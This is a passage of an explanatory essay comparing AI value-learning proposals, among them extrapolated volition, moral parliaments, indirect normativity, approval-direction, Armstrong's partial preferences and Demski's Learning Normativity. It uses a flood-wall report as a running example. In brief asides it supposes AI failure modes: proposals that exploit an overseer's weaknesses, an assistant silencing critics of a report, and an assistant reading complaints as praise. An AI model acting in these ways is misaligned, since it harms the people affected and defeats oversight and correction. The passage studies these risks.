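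Yudkowsky expects some extrapolations to go badly, and he names three measures of how badly. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much the person contradicts himself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to him as he is now. The user's two verdicts on the flood wall are an example of spread. When extrapolation diverges, he wants the system to leave options open and wait for people to decide, so an assistant built on this plan would recommend neither wall.

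He also wants the system to require less certainty for a warning than for an instruction. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this justifies filling our lives with cheesecake, but it would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. Similarly, the assistant might warn the user against letting the city sell the land that either wall would need.

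crazy88 and the co-author suggest settling disagreements with a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. The system would simulate versions of the user who had developed along different paths, and let them vote and trade. This gives conflicting advisers a way to reach a decision, and nobody has to live several lives and lose her memory in between. However, no member will have lived every life she is voting on, and the result depends on who gets a seat. With one member for each order of the arguments about the wall, the vote is a tie. A simulation accurate enough to vote well might also be a being with moral claims of its own.

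The bargaining rules matter as well. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in Bostrom's original version, where a randomly chosen member takes charge if talks fail. Suppose 99 members would each produce a result worth 1 to the others, and one member wants a result worth −100 to them. If talks fail, the others can expect

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01,$$

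so they would concede almost everything to the hundredth member to avoid it. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out random choice as the fallback.

Yudkowsky is cautious about the scheme. He warns that a helpful person should not act on a guess about a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are unreliable at this and too fond of running other people's lives. He has since described the scheme as a goal for a project's second advanced AI at the earliest. He also allows that different starting definitions may lead to different end points, each acceptable by its own standards. The flood-wall problem then recurs in the extrapolation procedure itself, because its result depends on where it starts.

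The Arbital entry offers a more modest response to unstable reflection. In its example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how the helper explains this, the helper can fall back on something simpler, such as letting her pick her own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

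### Judging worlds and judging actions

Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" covers any plan that gives an AI a procedure for finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, by Christiano, expresses the idea as a utility function over possible worlds $w$:

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be after idealised reflection}$$

The AI should then take the action with the highest expected $U$. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines this precisely. It describes a person, reconstructed from data about her brain, who has practically unlimited time and computing power in a simulated setting. The AI's goal is the utility function she finally settles on. The AI has to reason about the simulation's result but doesn't have to run it. To Christiano's knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would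 not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

The designers have to define the person, her surroundings and the point at which she has finished. If her surroundings happen to present the argument about damage first, the goal may permanently favour the estate. Christiano's definition gives her enough computing power to resist this, because she could simulate copies of herself who hear the arguments in different orders and study why they disagree. She would still have to choose a rule for settling the disagreement, and her choice might depend on what she had considered by then.

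Christiano later compared this kind of goal with a more modest one. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the AI picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$V(a) = \text{how good the user would consider } a \text{ upon reflection.}$$

This is the approval-directed agent again, except that approval now explicitly means approval after reflection. The designers have to define "the user" and "upon reflection", and Christiano considers the second a tricky philosophical problem. But judging an action takes much less reflection than judging a whole future. Christiano thinks people can evaluate an AI's action well enough to guide it if they know what the AI knows.

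He illustrates this with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Suppose the diamond is in box B, but the AI's evidence gives a 70% chance that it is in box A. A user who has the same evidence and thinks at least as long as the AI will approve of opening A. She is wrong, but an AI that cared only about the diamond would have opened A too, so relying on her approval does not make the outcome worse.

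Since the reflection is limited, real people can carry it out with help from AI systems, perhaps over a week, and developers can train on the results. Christiano considers this a major advantage, but a week may not be long enough for them to understand everything the AI knows. The AI's proposals might also still exploit the overseer's weaknesses.

The user's conclusion after limited reflection can still depend on the order in which she hears the arguments, but the assistant can sometimes act without having to pick one conclusion. Suppose the order determines which of two walls she ends up favouring. She would give 9 out of 10 to a report that recommends that wall and 3 to one that recommends the other. In either order, she would give 7 to a report that sets out both arguments and leaves the decision to her. If the assistant considers both orders equally likely, it expects a rating of 6 for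 recommending either wall and 7 for the open report, so it writes the open report. If she would rate the open report at 5, the assistant would recommend one of the walls instead, chosen at random.

### Armstrong's partial preferences

In a 2019 research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposes building a utility function from preferences a person already has, without simulating years of reflection. The basic unit is a partial preference, which is a simple comparison such as "A is better than B" together with the mental model the person was using when she made it. The user might think a longer report would be safer while picturing only the mayor's objections, not the residents who have to read it.

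*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarises how the system combines the partial preferences. The system first sorts them by level. "Shorter is better" belongs at the bottom, and "my liking for flattery shouldn't count" belongs above it because it is a preference about preferences. The system then combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level, until it has a utility function over whole histories of the world.

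The designers have to specify how to detect a partial preference, weigh it and translate it into the AI's own description of the world, and the commentary argues that most of the difficulty may lie in these steps. Someone who says she wants to stay healthy isn't referring to particular organs or cells. She might be happy to become a cyborg, but she wouldn't be if she valued her present organs themselves, so a system that picks the wrong level of description will make the wrong choice for her once the technology exists. The commentary also urges caution about the higher levels, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a system followed them.

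Unlike the others, Armstrong's method doesn't require a simulated version of the user to hear one consideration about the flood wall before the other. She already thinks that damage and promises both matter, so both enter the synthesis. Armstrong would fill gaps with short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change her much. This reduces the effect of order but doesn't remove it, since even a short question about a bet could reverse a preference in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments. Working from the top down is also a choice of order, and it lets a careless remark about her own values determine everything below it.

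### Ambitious and narrow value learning

These proposals differ in how much the system must know. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, another of Christiano's essays, describes two extremes. An ambitious value learner works out what the user wants in the very long run, well enough that it could keep pursuing her goals after her death. It might do things over months or years that she would never have thought of. A narrow value learner works out what she is trying to do now, such as arranging a meeting or finishing the flood report without offending the mayor, and helps her do it.

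*What is ambitious value learning?* defines the ambitious aim more exactly as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour. The function must be good enough that a system far more capable than people could maximise it and thereby improve the world by human standards. The essay is only about whether such a function can be defined, so it assumes the designers have unlimited computing power and data. They may even place people in simulated worlds with false memories and record what they do.

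The first argument for ambition is that narrow aims have drawbacks. A very capable system could make better long-term plans than any person, but the user can't benefit from them unless the system knows what she ultimately wants. Narrow aims also go out of date, as when the assistant kept booking Miriam's vaccinations after the flu had disappeared. And a system that pursues a narrow aim without limit can still do harm, for example by silencing critics of the flood report so that nothing offends the mayor.

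However, it is unclear whether the function exists. The essay's author suggests in the comments that one could in principle rank every possible course of action, take the best and find a utility function that recommends it. Another commenter objects that "best" assumes a standard, and that people may never know whether they have found it. Chang's point about hard choices also applies, since some of the options may not have a complete ranking.

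Another worry in the same discussion is that a person with different experiences would have different values, so there may be no single function to recover from the simulated lives. One commenter proposes that the system first learn how the user wants to work out her values, perhaps somewhere safe, with good company and no pressure. It would then learn her values only from lives that meet those conditions. The author replies that this assumes that her views about how to reflect contain no errors. For example, she may say she doesn't want any AI trying to change her mind, even though she would have been better off hearing its arguments.

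Narrow value learning needs none of this. Researchers already do it when they train systems on demonstrations and comparisons. If the user's preferences are inconsistent, a narrow learner only has to do about as well as she would and make improvements that she would recognise. Its mistakes are also easier for her to spot, because she knows her current goals. For an assistant that writes reports, narrow learning seems clearly better. The case for ambitious value learning gets stronger as systems begin to act for years without anybody checking their work.

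Even when the assistant leaves reflection to the user, however, it can still influence her conclusion. The open report on the flood wall has to put one argument first. If she reads it as the invented case assumes, the order determines which wall she favours, even though the assistant was only trying to help her finish a report. The assistant could show her the arguments in both orders or tell her that the order may matter, but either would help only if she can notice the effect in herself.

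### When no feedback is final

All of these proposals eventually treat something as final, whether it is the adviser's recommendation, the outcome of a simulation or the user's view of her present task. Demski's *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda from 2020, asks how a system could learn if nothing were final. Any feedback might be mistaken, and so might any rule for interpreting it, but both still carry information.

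Suppose the user gives a draft an eight. Later she tells the assistant that she marks agreeable drafts too generously, so it lowers its estimate of that draft. Some weeks later, she says she has been overdoing this correction and punishing drafts merely for being polite. Her second comment is evidence about how to read her first, which was evidence about how to read the mark. Demski wants the system to learn at every level like this, and to apply what it learns at one level to the others. He also wants people to be able to criticise both its conclusions and how it reached them.

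Demski's approach would let the user correct the model of her behaviour that CIRL's designers have to set in advance. This is a considerable gain, because a misreading of her would no longer have to be permanent.

It also removes the fixed point that the other proposals relied on. If the assistant can reinterpret everything the user says, it could read an angry complaint as praise, and her protest at this as further praise. Mindermann and Armstrong's result implies that the data alone won't rule out such a reading. The assistant therefore needs a starting interpretation in which complaints usually mean that something is wrong, and it should depart from that interpretation only on strong evidence. The designers supply the starting interpretation. They can let the user revise it, but the assistant will use the original to interpret her first revision.

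The target also settles only if her corrections get smaller. Suppose her first correction moves the assistant's estimate by $c$, and each later one moves it by at most a fraction $k$ of the one before. For $k$ below 1, the total movement is at most

$$c + kc + k^2c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-k}.$$

If $c$ is 2 marks and $k$ is 0.5, all her corrections together can't move the estimate by more than 4 marks. If each correction is as large as the last, there is no such limit, and the estimate may swing back and forth indefinitely. The method doesn't guarantee that $k$ is below 1. Whether it is depends on the user, and $k$ may be below 1 for her taste in prose but not for her views on what a city owes its residents.

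Settling on an answer doesn't prove success either, since both versions of the user in the flood-wall case would have settled on a wall. A better test would start several assistants with different interpretations of what she values and see whether her corrections make them converge. If they do, the result depends more on her than on the designers. If the assistants end up with different interpretations, her approval of the one she has been using can't show which of them understood her.
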